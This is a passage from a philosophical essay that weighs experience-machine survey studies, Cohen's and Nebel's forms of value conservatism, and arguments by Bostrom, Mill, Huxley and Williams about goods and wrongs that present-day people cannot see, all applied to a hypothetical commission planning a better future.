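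Nozick expected people to refuse. He thinks that if they do, something must matter to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He suggests that people want to do things and not only experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Nozick then adds more machines to supply what is missing. A transformation machine would make someone brave or kind before she plugged in, but he thinks she would still refuse. A result machine would bring about in the world any result she would have produced. Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. He concludes that people may want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality."

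The commission's future is rather like a result machine. Ruth's patients are well, as she would want, but not because of anything she did. People there still do real things with real friends, though, so someone could refuse the experience machine and still be quite happy in the commission's future.

Philosophers have mostly used Nozick's machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasure and pain are all that make a life good or bad for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality, and the best explanation is supposedly that reality is valuable in itself. But everyone who considers Nozick's offer starts outside the machine, so status quo bias could also explain the preference. The argument is weaker if that explanation is as good or better.

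### Starting inside the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the starting point. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells the reader that their whole life so far has been a computer program. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes a version in which the machine's operators connected the wrong person by mistake. They apologize and offer a choice between returning to real life and staying connected with no memory of the conversation.

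De Brigard gave groups of 24 students different versions of the scenario. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% preferred to stay in the machine. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 50% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version, where students may have preferred the machine just to avoid prison.

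The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students declined reality even though it offered wealth as well as truth. With only 24 students, though, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. As Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reversing the starting point also only moves the bias to the other side, because the machine is now the familiar option.

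Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the student had ever known. The philosopher Basil Smith made this criticism in 2011 and ran his own surveys with a more varied group of people in two countries. In his scenario, leaving meant starting life again in reality, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's similar scenario. Smith's results suggest that some of what looked like status quo bias was reluctance to lose relationships. He also doubts that survey respondents can put themselves in the position of someone who really faces this choice.

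### Starting halfway

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias from both sides. In 2012, he surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand, giving each student one scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 (about 84%) chose reality. Many of these 66 gave reasons that Nozick had asked readers to ignore. By Weijers's count, 34% of them rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

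In Weijers's balanced version, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without knowing it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming the machine would always work. This time 54.5% chose the machine.

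That is about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version, but the balanced starting point accounts for only part of the increase. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks the increase into steps.

| Change to the scenario | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Reduce other distractions in Nozick's story | 16 points |
| Choose for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
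| Let the stranger start with half his life in each | 12 points |

Only the last step changes the starting point, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a 2011 survey, Weijers found that it raised the share from 48% to just over 60%, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. In the 2012 survey it had no clear effect. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since Boris's life isn't the student's own, but people may just be more willing to let someone else take an odd risk.

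*The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (Löhr, 2019) also found that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers in the study were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story.

### Pills, families and equal happiness

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted Nozick's experience machine in a short version of the thought experiment, but 53% accepted a pill that provided pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the increase. But someone who takes the pill gives up having feelings that suit her situation while still seeing the real world and meeting real people, so the study doesn't show that people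 would give up reality if the machine were more convenient.

People's answers depend a great deal on what happens to their family and friends. In the later survey that Weijers presented in 2018, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered separate machines and would be out of reach either way. Of these, 68% said they should accept. Much of the appeal of reality therefore seems to come from the particular people in it. This could be attachment to the familiar, but few people would call love for their family a bias.

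In the Boris scenario, the machine promised much more pleasure than reality. Someone who thought reality had some final value could still choose the machine if she thought the extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

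The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rowland's study as badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Rowland asked everyone to explain their answer and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many others had been indifferent, they should have split roughly evenly between the two answers.

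A better objection is that someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality when she would be equally happy either way, in case she is wrong. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that people prefer the real life in such comparisons because it does some good for others, which is separate from what is best for the person living it.

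### What a biased judge can still be right about

Whether people refuse the machine depends on how the choice is presented. The share who choose reality falls from 84% with Nozick's wording to about 45% when they choose for Boris, who has already spent half his life in the machine. But the machine offered Boris far more enjoyment, so almost nobody should have chosen reality for him if they cared only about pleasure. Nearly half did, even though the scenario gave them no familiar life to protect. Weijers concludes that his version provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. That seems fair if the question is whether reality outweighs a great deal of pleasure, but it is too cautious if the question is whether people think reality matters at all. Rowland's survey also suggests that they do.

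De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. He adds that people find meaning and fulfillment in virtual places such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet other real people, which nobody in Nozick's machine does.

Even if bias explained every refusal, people in the machine might still lose something. A father who insists that his daughter is the best violinist in the school is a poor judge, but she may in fact be the best, and finding out requires listening to her play. Similarly, bias can make Ruth's unease worthless as evidence that the commission's list omits a good, but the bias is not evidence that the list is complete. A preference is also a bias only if it is unjustified, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen has defended, on principle, a preference for existing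 valuable things.

The commissioners could adapt the California experiment to Ruth's complaint. They would ask one group to imagine having always lived in their future, where machines do all the necessary work. A second group would imagine having always lived in a world just as healthy and rich, but where neighbors cook, build and look after small children for each other. Each person could then stay or switch to the other world. If most people in both groups stayed, Ruth's reaction would look much more like attachment to the familiar. If most people in both groups chose the world where neighbors need each other, familiarity could not explain her reaction.

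The commissioners would also have to ask people for their reasons. Some people in the first group might like the neighbors' world but still refuse to switch off working machines because a need they had created on purpose would feel fake, as Callard would expect.

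## Whether existing goods may outweigh better replacements

Suppose the commissioners allow for bias, revise their future so that people are needed in it, and ask Ruth to vote again. She might still refuse. Her town has a choir that her grandmother sang in, a covered market and a path along the river. The future has better choirs, markets and rivers, but not these particular ones.

She can argue from value conservatism, the view that there is reason to keep existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, wrote an influential defence of it. He doesn't claim that the present is best, so he doesn't have to pass the reversal test by explaining why a change in either direction would make things worse.

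### Cohen and his college

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes a bias in favor of keeping what has value, and separates three ideas in it. The first is particular valuing, which means valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. If a sculptor could make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one, a person who happily agreed would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty. The second is personal valuing, which means valuing a thing because of one's relation to it. Cohen's example is his favorite pencil eraser, which he did not think especially valuable. The third is that people must accept some things as given, because not everything can or should be shaped to human aims.

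Cohen says least about the third idea, which he thought too deep to explore in the essay. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson treats it as the basis of the other two. He argues that if people regard everything as theirs to remake, nothing outside their own will limits their choices, and it becomes hard to see why any choice matters. This argument applies more to Bostrom's solved world, where people can redesign human nature, than to the commission's future, where they mostly stop being ill and poor.

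All Souls College, Oxford, where Cohen held a chair, prompted the essay. Otsuka (2012) explains in his *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings that someone had proposed that the college accept outside funding, and Cohen wanted to preserve it as it was. Cohen later replaced All Souls with a fictional college because he feared readers would mock the argument as loyalty to his own elite institution. Otsuka restored the real name after Cohen's death.

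The fear had some basis, because Cohen belonged to All Souls and his reluctance to change it could have come from particular valuing, personal valuing or both. The opinion of someone who admired the college but had never worked there would be better evidence that it was worth keeping for its own sake.

Cohen defends a bias in favor of existing value, but he exempts injustice because it isn't valuable. He rejected political conservatism because he thought it conserved injustice. As an egalitarian, he considered inequalities that come from sheer luck unjust. Ruth therefore can't use his argument to defend keeping poverty or disease.

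McPherson doubts that Cohen can both accept what is given and want to cancel every effect of luck on what people own, since the talents and circumstances people are born with are also given. McPherson thinks a conservative of Cohen's kind should want everyone to have enough, rather than equal shares. Cohen could answer that only some given things must be accepted, but he would then need to explain which.

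### Every kind of good, and none of the same things

When Ruth said she would miss being needed, she named a kind of good that the commissioners could add to their list. They can't account for Cohen's loss this way. Suppose the list is complete and the future contains more of every good on it than the present does. People might still have replaced every painting, building, language and stretch of countryside that exists today. The list would show no loss, because it records how much of each good a world contains and not which things have it.

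The methods for naming a missing good would not reveal this loss either. If Ruth changed one feature of the future at a time, she would never find one that was missing. Planners who forget a kind of good may be able to add it later, but once they have pulled down the market, they can only build another one, so they can prevent this loss only before the replacement.

### The size of the premium

Cohen thinks existing things should sometimes give way to better replacements. Bader (2013), in a review that shares the title of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses Cohen's view as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the replacement premium, which is the extra weight the existing thing gets for already existing. On this view, people should replace it only if the gain in value exceeds the premium, or *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

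In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) suggests modelling the premium as a multiplier, so that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is. Suppose Ruth's market is worth 100 and the council could replace it with one worth 125.

| Multiplier | Premium | The old market counts as | The new market | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | replace |
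| 1.2 | 20 | 120 | 125 | replace |
| 1.3 | 30 | 130 | 125 | keep |
| 3.0 | 200 | 300 | 125 | keep |

The markets are the same in every row. Two councillors could agree on the value of both markets and accept Cohen's argument, yet vote differently because one applied a premium of 20 and the other 30. Quigley considers a multiplier of 3 indefensible, but that leaves a wide range of possible multipliers.

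Cohen declined to say more precisely how much the value of existing things weighs against other values. In an early version of the essay, he wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) replies that how much one value weighs against another is surely a philosophical question, and that people need the answer to decide what to do. Harry is right at least about the commission's case, since its members already know that old things are worth something and need to know how much.

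A premium also leads to odd results over time because, as Bader points out, the replacement gets its own premium once it exists. With a multiplier of 1.2, the council should not replace the old market with one worth 115, because the old one counts as 120. But if the council goes ahead, the new market will count as 138, and people who rightly opposed the plan will have reason to be glad that they lost.

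The order of choices also matters. The council should have chosen the market worth 125, which was enough of an improvement to justify demolition. But after wrongly building the one worth 115, it should keep it, because that market now counts as 138, so the best option is no longer available and the council has nothing to correct.

Applied to a whole society, a premium on existing goods would favor sudden change over gradual change. If each generation could replace everything with something 10% better, generations that applied a 20% premium would all refuse. Eight such steps would more than double the value of the world, and the same premium would allow that change if it came all at once. Karnofsky expects the best futures to come through small steps. The premium would block small steps that replace existing goods with slightly better ones, but it gives no reason to refuse the many steps that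 replace nothing of value, such as introducing a vaccine.

Bader also asks whether existing bad things deserve extra hostility if existing good things deserve extra protection. A town that thought so might replace an ugly bridge with a slightly uglier one, then replace that in turn, and regard each step as progress. Cohen could avoid this by giving a premium only to good things, but he doesn't explain why good and bad things should differ. Bader concludes that assigning extra value to existing things is probably the wrong way to show that they are not dispensable. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status people must respect.

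### Three grounds for keeping a thing

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) distinguishes three versions of value conservatism by their reasons for keeping things. On Cohen's version, which Nebel calls existential conservatism, we have reason to preserve any existing thing whose value does not depend on its consequences, even when we could replace it with something as good or better.

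Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things themselves and not only about their value, but he denies that this is enough to justify keeping them. Suppose someone owns a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is just as valuable for the same reason. The owner may have cared about the first dress for its own sake, but it isn't obvious that she has much to regret.

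He also thinks Cohen's version applies to too many things. A chalk drawing on a footpath is valuable, but nobody has reason to make it last forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a better one is available. Cohen's version also has the wrong implication when the replacement has already happened. If All Souls had just admitted undergraduates, begun hosting children's parties and become a Christian rock label, a conservative would want to change it back. Existential conservatism gives no reason to restore the old college and some reason to protect the new one.

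Quigley describes a thought experiment that another philosopher, Daniel O'Brien, intended as a purer test. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until somebody destroys it. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both. Anyone who prefers the second history for no selfish reason seems to think that destroying a valuable thing is bad in itself. Quigley grants that some people have this intuition, but doubts that it is strong enough to explain why nearly everyone is loyal to what they have. It would not be insane to be indifferent between the two histories.

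Samuel Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism bases the reason to preserve something on people's attitudes. If we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it. Valuing something partly involves being attached to it, and we can't be attached to something we have never been acquainted with. We therefore can't yet value a replacement that doesn't exist, which explains why we favor what we have. This version handles chalk drawings easily, since people may value them partly because they fade.

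Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism leaves too much out. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature himself, but he thinks he has some reason to preserve them. He thinks he should prevent the loss of opera, if he easily can, even if the people who love it would come to love something else even more and end up very slightly better off. This is his reply to the suggestion that he should preserve opera because its loss would harm them. Attitudinal conservatism also doesn't protect a great work of art that nobody appreciates, or a wilderness that nobody has visited.

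Nebel's own proposal is object-affecting conservatism. He thinks that some things, above all people, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we should therefore want things to go well for them. On his view, we have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, lasting longer is good for it. He rejects a picture of value that he finds in Moore, on which goodness is like mass. Exchanging one three-gram object for another loses no mass, and if goodness worked the same way, exchanging one person for an equally happy one would lose nothing.

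The view that some things are worth caring about for their own sake explains why a replacement doesn't cancel the loss. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss out. Similarly, destroying a friendship is bad for that friendship, but failing to start another is not bad for any friendship. The view doesn't protect the Nazi Party, which is not worth caring about for its own sake, or pleasure, which matters for the sake of the person who feels it.

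How much this helps Ruth depends on whether anything can be good or bad for a market. Nebel is inclined to think works of art, ecosystems and relationships have a good of their own, but he doesn't insist on it. Critics who think only people and animals have one can accept his principle and still hold that the council may demolish the market.

### Attachment and contentment

Quigley thinks neither Cohen nor Nebel can explain the wish to restore things. In Nebel's examples, the replacement is worth less than the original, so anyone who cares only about value would want the original back. If the two were equally valuable, the replacement would deserve as much respect as the original and have the advantage of still existing.

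Quigley therefore starts from attachment. People put time and attention into the things around them, become sensitive to what is good in them, and come to rely on them. Losing such a thing hurts, which gives them reason to restore it. As the hurt fades over the years, that reason weakens. He applies the account to things of no special value, such as Cohen's eraser. It even covers things that have never existed. For example, someone who has spent years designing her dream house has reason to prefer it to a slightly better house that she had no part in planning.

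None of this shows that attachment is good. People could try to train themselves out of it, but Quigley thinks Cohen's idea of accepting the given explains why they shouldn't. Someone who was always ready to exchange her husband for a slightly better one would probably be unhappy, even if each exchange were an improvement. But she can't become content with her husband by calculating that she would be happier not to compare him with the alternatives, because calculating this already involves comparing them. Quigley suggests that a conservative may put up with more harm before she starts to deliberate.

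He ultimately sees no conflict with making the world as good as possible, because the pain of losing things and the contentment of people who accept what they have both count toward the total. This makes the view easy to accept, but it supports Ruth's position less than Cohen's view does. Ruth claimed that the market itself mattered. On this view, the commissioners could count her distress at losing it as a cost and still demolish it if the benefits were larger.

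He answers Nebel on distant wildernesses by saying that few people feel strongly about them. He notes that many people happily eat factory-farmed animals, which have a better claim to moral status than planets do. This is a fair point about what people feel but a weaker argument about what has value, since people may be wrong about the animals as well as the wildernesses.

### History as a source of value

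Consequentialists can reply to Cohen without any premium. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. The wedding ring had this kind of value because of who once wore it. If the council valued Ruth's market at 100 for its looks and usefulness, and its history is worth another 30, then the market is worth 130 and the new one, at 125, was never better.

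The verdict is the same as with a premium of 30, but the reasoning avoids one of Bader's problems. A new market gets no bonus merely for existing, since on its first day it has almost no history. The commissioners can also list the loss of particular things again, because if history has final value, a future that has replaced everything old contains less of a kind of good.

Sass thinks the conservative can still reply that people may have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than the amount of value in them would suggest. Suppose the council could demolish the market to hold an event so memorable that the new site would soon have more history than the old one. This would be a good plan if the only aim were to have more history, but most people would think it a bad one. Sass suggests two explanations that do not depend on results. People may owe respect to their cultural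 heritage, or having the right kind of connection with it may be a virtue.

### Two centuries later

The commission's future is two hundred years away. Ruth and everyone she knows will have died by then whether or not anybody adopts the plan, so the plan doesn't replace them. It could replace things that would otherwise have lasted, such as languages, landscapes, buildings and institutions. Nebel and Quigley discuss fading attachment themselves, but the other implications for such a future described below are inferences from their views and those of Cohen, Scheffler and Sass.

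On Cohen's version, the commissioners have a reason now not to destroy the market. People born after its demolition would have no such reason to rebuild it, and would have reason to protect whatever stood there instead. Both generations could apply the same principle correctly and still disagree about whether to bring the market back. Bader explains that Cohen also extends his bias to things that will exist whatever anyone chooses. If a flood is certain to destroy the market and an equally good one is certain to replace it, Cohen thinks this bias gives no reason for regret. Only losses that would not happen anyway count against the commission's plan.

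In Scheffler's version, the loss depends on whether anybody still values what has gone. Nebel accepts that people cannot stay loyal forever to what they first valued. It seems to follow that a slow transition causes less loss than a fast one, and that a council could avoid this loss by waiting until everyone who loved the market had died. The council could speed this up by discouraging children from going there, which makes it doubtful that attachment is all that matters. But people can pass their attachments on. Ruth loves the choir partly because her grandmother sang in it, and a choir that keeps recruiting children could have members who love it in two hundred years.

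Quigley's account gives a similar result for the market, since grief for it would fade. The account is more relevant to life after the change, when people in the commission's future would be attached to their own towns and would lose as much as Ruth if planners kept replacing those towns with better ones. On this account, a utopia that people could settle into would be better than one that improved every year and let nobody get used to anything. His point about the dream house also supports the other side, because commissioners who have spent years on their plan may have become attached to it.

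If Nebel is right, it doesn't matter whether anyone remembers what was lost. Bulldozing a forest is just as bad for the forest whether or not anyone alive has walked in it. The length of the transition matters only if it changes what happens to the forest. But if only people and animals have a good of their own, a gradual change in which every person and animal lived out a full life might not destroy anything his principle protects.

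Historical significance may even grow after attachments have gone. Sass notes that the civilization that built the Pyramids vanished long ago, yet many people would still see their destruction as a tragedy. He adds that relevance to a living culture may strengthen the reasons to preserve something, as with the burial sites of an indigenous people. For Ruth's market, age could strengthen the reasons for preservation while lost relevance weakens them. In two hundred years nobody may shop there, but it would be one of the few places left where people had once bought food because they needed to.

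## Future goods and present evils that people today cannot see

The commissioners could complain that Ruth has an unfair advantage, because she can visit the market she wants to keep, while nobody can yet experience a good that people will first discover in a hundred years. The commissioners' list contains only goods that people already know about, so it may omit much of what would make the future worth having. It may also overlook serious wrongs in the present, if people are too used to them to notice.

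### Apes who expected bananas

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), Bostrom imagines the great apes asking whether they should evolve into humans. They list having a lot of bananas as an advantage. Bostrom says that people can now have unlimited bananas, but that there is more to being human than that.

The apes were right about the bananas, but they listed only things that an ape could want, so they left out poetry and mathematics. The commission's list of health, comfort and free time may likewise be limited to what people today can want, in which case a future two centuries away could be far better than its score suggests.

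Bostrom doesn't say what reasons the apes gave against becoming human. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas, since one species now dominates the planet and the other is close to annihilation. An ape who foresaw this would have had a good reason to vote no. Humans are also the ones who decide that becoming human was worthwhile, and they value what humans have.

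### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the bananas to criticize what he calls concrete utopias, which people imagine in specific terms and on a human scale. One of his friends, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Most utopias in novels are concrete, and so is the commission's future, with its long lives, old friends and music.

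Orwell and Karnofsky worried that such futures sound unappealing, but Carlsmith worries more that they are too small. He thinks we can learn very little about how good a society could be from our failure to describe a perfect one. In his view, the difference between a repaired version of today's world and the best possible future is more like the difference between being asleep and being awake than the difference between a mediocre job and a beach holiday.

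A sublime utopia is one whose author stresses how far it lies beyond present understanding. This avoids the apes' mistake, but it can leave the reader with nothing to want. Carlsmith compares two ideas of heaven. In the concrete one, angels sing hymns and people see their families again, but this may not appeal to people who dislike hymns. In the sublime one, the soul enjoys an eternal union with God that no finite mind can grasp. This second heaven has no hymns to object to, but it is hard to look forward to.

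Even Bostrom has trouble judging the most extreme possible futures. He told Khatchadourian about one in which trillions of digital minds merge into a kind of soup. Many religions describe merging with something greater as a form of heaven, but he found it hard to grasp what would happen in the soup and did not know whether it would be a good outcome.

### What the best moments of a life show

Carlsmith thinks the best way to make a sublime utopia more concrete is to start from the best moments of people's lives and imagine going further in the same direction. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) does this in the voice of a possible future self writing to a present-day human. The future self asks the human to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in prayer or in a triumph shared with friends. At such a moment, a person may feel that she was asleep until then and wonder why life can't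 always be like this. Within an hour, ordinary life has dulled the memory.

The writer claims that even this moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. To get there, people would have to live much longer, expand their minds and raise their capacity for well-being.

The original version of the letter called the memory of such moments a "fading proof" that a higher life is possible, and Carlsmith thinks "proof" is a good word. The moments do prove the modest claim that a human brain can have such experiences, since someone has had them. But they are weaker evidence for the life the letter promises, which is much better than those moments and stays that way.

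People's moments of bliss have all ended, so they can't show that bliss can last. Bostrom admits that people feel some relief when normal life returns, because they "are not built for lasting bliss." He answers that technology could rebuild them. Perhaps it could, but if Orwell is right that happiness depends on contrast, the engineers would have to change what makes people happy as well as how long their happiness lasts.

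Carlsmith argues that much better moments are possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at a few hundred meters per second at most, both far from the physical limits. Small changes in its chemistry already make a dramatic difference to how good life feels. It would be surprising if the human brain were already capable of the best experiences possible.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) adds some evidence from a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said that the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. If people's best experiences were close to a ceiling, we would expect them to be similar in intensity, as the fastest sprinters' times are similar. A large gap suggests that even better experiences are possible. But the survey was preliminary, people were comparing memories, and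 intensity is not the same as value, since painful experiences such as passing a kidney stone are also intense.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote the novelist Dostoevsky, who said that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought. They doubt that he would really have made the trade. His case shows that a brain can produce overwhelming joy when nothing especially good is happening. This is encouraging to someone who thinks pleasure is the only final value, but it gives everyone else a reason to ask what a blissful future would contain besides bliss.

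The feeling of having woken up can also be wrong. When William James experimented with nitrous oxide, he covered sheet after sheet with phrases that seemed infinitely rational as he wrote them. Once sober, he thought they were meaningless drivel, so he had been wrong about his insight, though not about how much pleasure he felt.

It is also hard to know how to extend a good moment into something better. Suppose the best moment of Ruth's life came at dawn on a children's ward, when a girl she had watched all night opened her eyes and asked for toast. We could imagine Ruth feeling even more joy, but that could happen with or without the girl. We could instead extend what the joy was about, a child's recovery, but that would require children to be sicker. Neither seems much like a higher form of the same good, and we can't tell from the memory what would be.

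Carlsmith hopes that people who fully understood a utopia would still recognize in it what first moved them in love or beauty. The letter's writer makes this harder to believe by saying that what he has "is not more of what you have". Carlsmith also suggests that he could be mistaken, because there may be vast numbers of possible experiences and human values may be too small for people to care about most of them.

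### Moore's limit

Moore holds that nobody is entitled to claim that something unimaginable would be better than the goods we know, which counts against the commissioners here. But in section 111 of *The Ideal*, he adds that nobody is entitled to deny it either. His principle of organic unities implies that a whole that lacks some goods may be better than one that has them all, so the best whole may lack every good we know.

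Under this rule, the commissioners can't add 50 points to their future for goods nobody can imagine, and Ruth can't insist that no such goods exist. They can compare only wholes made of elements they know. Even if one of these wholes beats every rival, Moore says we could claim only that it is better than the others, not that it is perfect.

Moore may be too strict, because people can have evidence about a good without being able to imagine it. A woman deaf from birth can't imagine the sound of a symphony, but she can see that hearing people travel across a country to listen to one, and sometimes weep. She has reason to think they get something very valuable from it. Bostrom similarly asks readers to imagine a world without music, and then to wonder what other harmonies might exist that they lack the ears to hear. The deaf woman can ask people who have heard music, but nobody can yet tell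 us about these other harmonies.

### Who could compare the two lives

The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the right people to judge between two pleasures are those who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not from a sense of moral duty, he argued, then that one is more desirable, even if it brings more discontent. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagreed would do so because he knew only his own side of the question.

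Mill was comparing pleasures, but we can apply his test to whole lives. Ruth fails it, since she has never lived in a world without illness. The people of the commission's future would fail it too, because none of them will have nursed a stranger who had nobody else.

Bostrom gives his letter-writer the qualifications that Mill asks for. The writer has read every library and experienced human life in slums, palaces, farms and sweatshops. He promises that anyone who visited him for a day would call Utopia home from then on. But he is a character in a letter, so his verdict is Bostrom's guess about what such a judge would think. He has also probably not experienced what a sweatshop worker does. Being unable to leave is a large part of her life, and a visitor who knows he can go home to Utopia has not felt that.

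A day in Utopia would also be a poor test of it. James spent a week at Chautauqua, liked it throughout, and realized only when he left that he was glad to go. If Utopia's technology can produce as much pleasure as the letter claims, a visitor might want to stay even if something were missing.

A judge who spent thirty years in each world would do better, but her life in the first would shape what she looked for in the second. Mill faced a related problem, which is that some people who know the higher pleasures still choose the lower ones. He blamed temptation and weak character. That may often be true, but the same explanation lets someone dismiss any judge whose answer they disagree with.

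The philosopher L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, which make this sort of comparison harder still. Such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and also changes what she cares about. In Paul's best-known example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they assure you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it as a mere human. You can't work out how good it would be for you by imagining it. You also can't tell whether your friends are glad because the life is better or because vampires like being vampires. Paul makes the same point about having a first child.

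She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Curiosity could be a fine reason for Ruth to visit the commission's future, but it is a weaker reason to vote for a policy that will decide how other people, most of them not yet born, will live.

Another philosopher, Elizabeth Harman, thinks that other people's testimony can often tell us enough. But she has also shown that being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't always mean the choice was right. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will probably love the child and be unable to wish he had never been born, but it doesn't follow that she was right not to wait. Similarly, people in the commission's future will be glad of the world that contains everyone they love, just as people now are glad of theirs.

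### The contented citizens and the Savage

Satisfaction is an even worse guide when people have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Sen thought the widows were more deprived than the widowers, but hardly any of the widows said their health was poor, while nearly half the widowers did.

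Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that future people might engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible. A future could then lose most of its potential value without anyone in it being discontented.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the standard fictional example. Its World State grows people in bottles, trains them as children to like the work they will do, and gives them a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. They stay young and healthy, and they never want what they can't have. John grew up outside this society, on a reservation in New Mexico, with an old volume of Shakespeare. He tells Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin instead of comfort, and he agrees that he is claiming the right to be unhappy.

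Readers usually side with John. Mill's test does not clearly do so, because the characters who know something of both lives disagree.

| Character | Life known first | Other life known | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most citizens | World State | None | What they have |
| Linda, John's mother | World State | Over twenty years on the reservation | To go back to London and soma |
| John | The reservation | A short time in London | To escape the World State |
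| Mustapha Mond | World State | Forbidden science and books | To keep both from other people |
| Helmholtz Watson | World State | None | To write something better than slogans |

Linda knows both lives better than her son John does, and she prefers soma. But she grew up with soma, just as he grew up with Shakespeare. The World State trained its citizens to be content, so they would be content even if their world lacked something important. John would probably be unhappy in London even if it lacked nothing important. We would expect both reactions whichever world was better, so neither is much evidence about which one is.

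Helmholtz is a better witness. He is handsome and successful, and the World State has trained him, like everyone else, to love it. Even so, he feels he has something important to say, though he doesn't know what. When Mond exiles him, he asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks wind and storms will help him write. A complaint is stronger evidence when it goes against the upbringing of the person making it. Friedan's housewives, who were real people, were in a similar position.

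Good evidence against Ruth would have the same form. If nurses who had loved their work entered the commission's future expecting to hate it, and after ten years could not see what they had been afraid of losing, she should take that seriously, provided nobody had altered their brains to help them adapt.

The citizens' pleasure in Brave New World is real, and on most theories it still makes their lives better than they would be without it. Huxley also made the choice easier for himself by offering John only the World State or life on the reservation. In a 1946 foreword, he regretted this and said he would now add a third possibility, a saner community between the two.

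### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

People who adapt to a missing good can also adapt to an evil. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably guilty of some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious, as death and slavery are, it happens on a large scale, and much of society shares responsibility for it.

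Williams first points out that almost every past society did terrible things, and that many of the people who did them seem to have been sincere. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have thought their values were right, and it would be remarkable if ours were the first to be correct. Williams adds that a generation with no moral mistakes would probably have been raised by people who had very few. Ours was not, since his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

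His other argument does not depend on history. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, what is just, how to punish, and what it owes to distant strangers or future people. Suppose there are fifteen such questions, and we are 95% sure on each that we are not making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, the chance that we are making no such mistake is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be making at least one.

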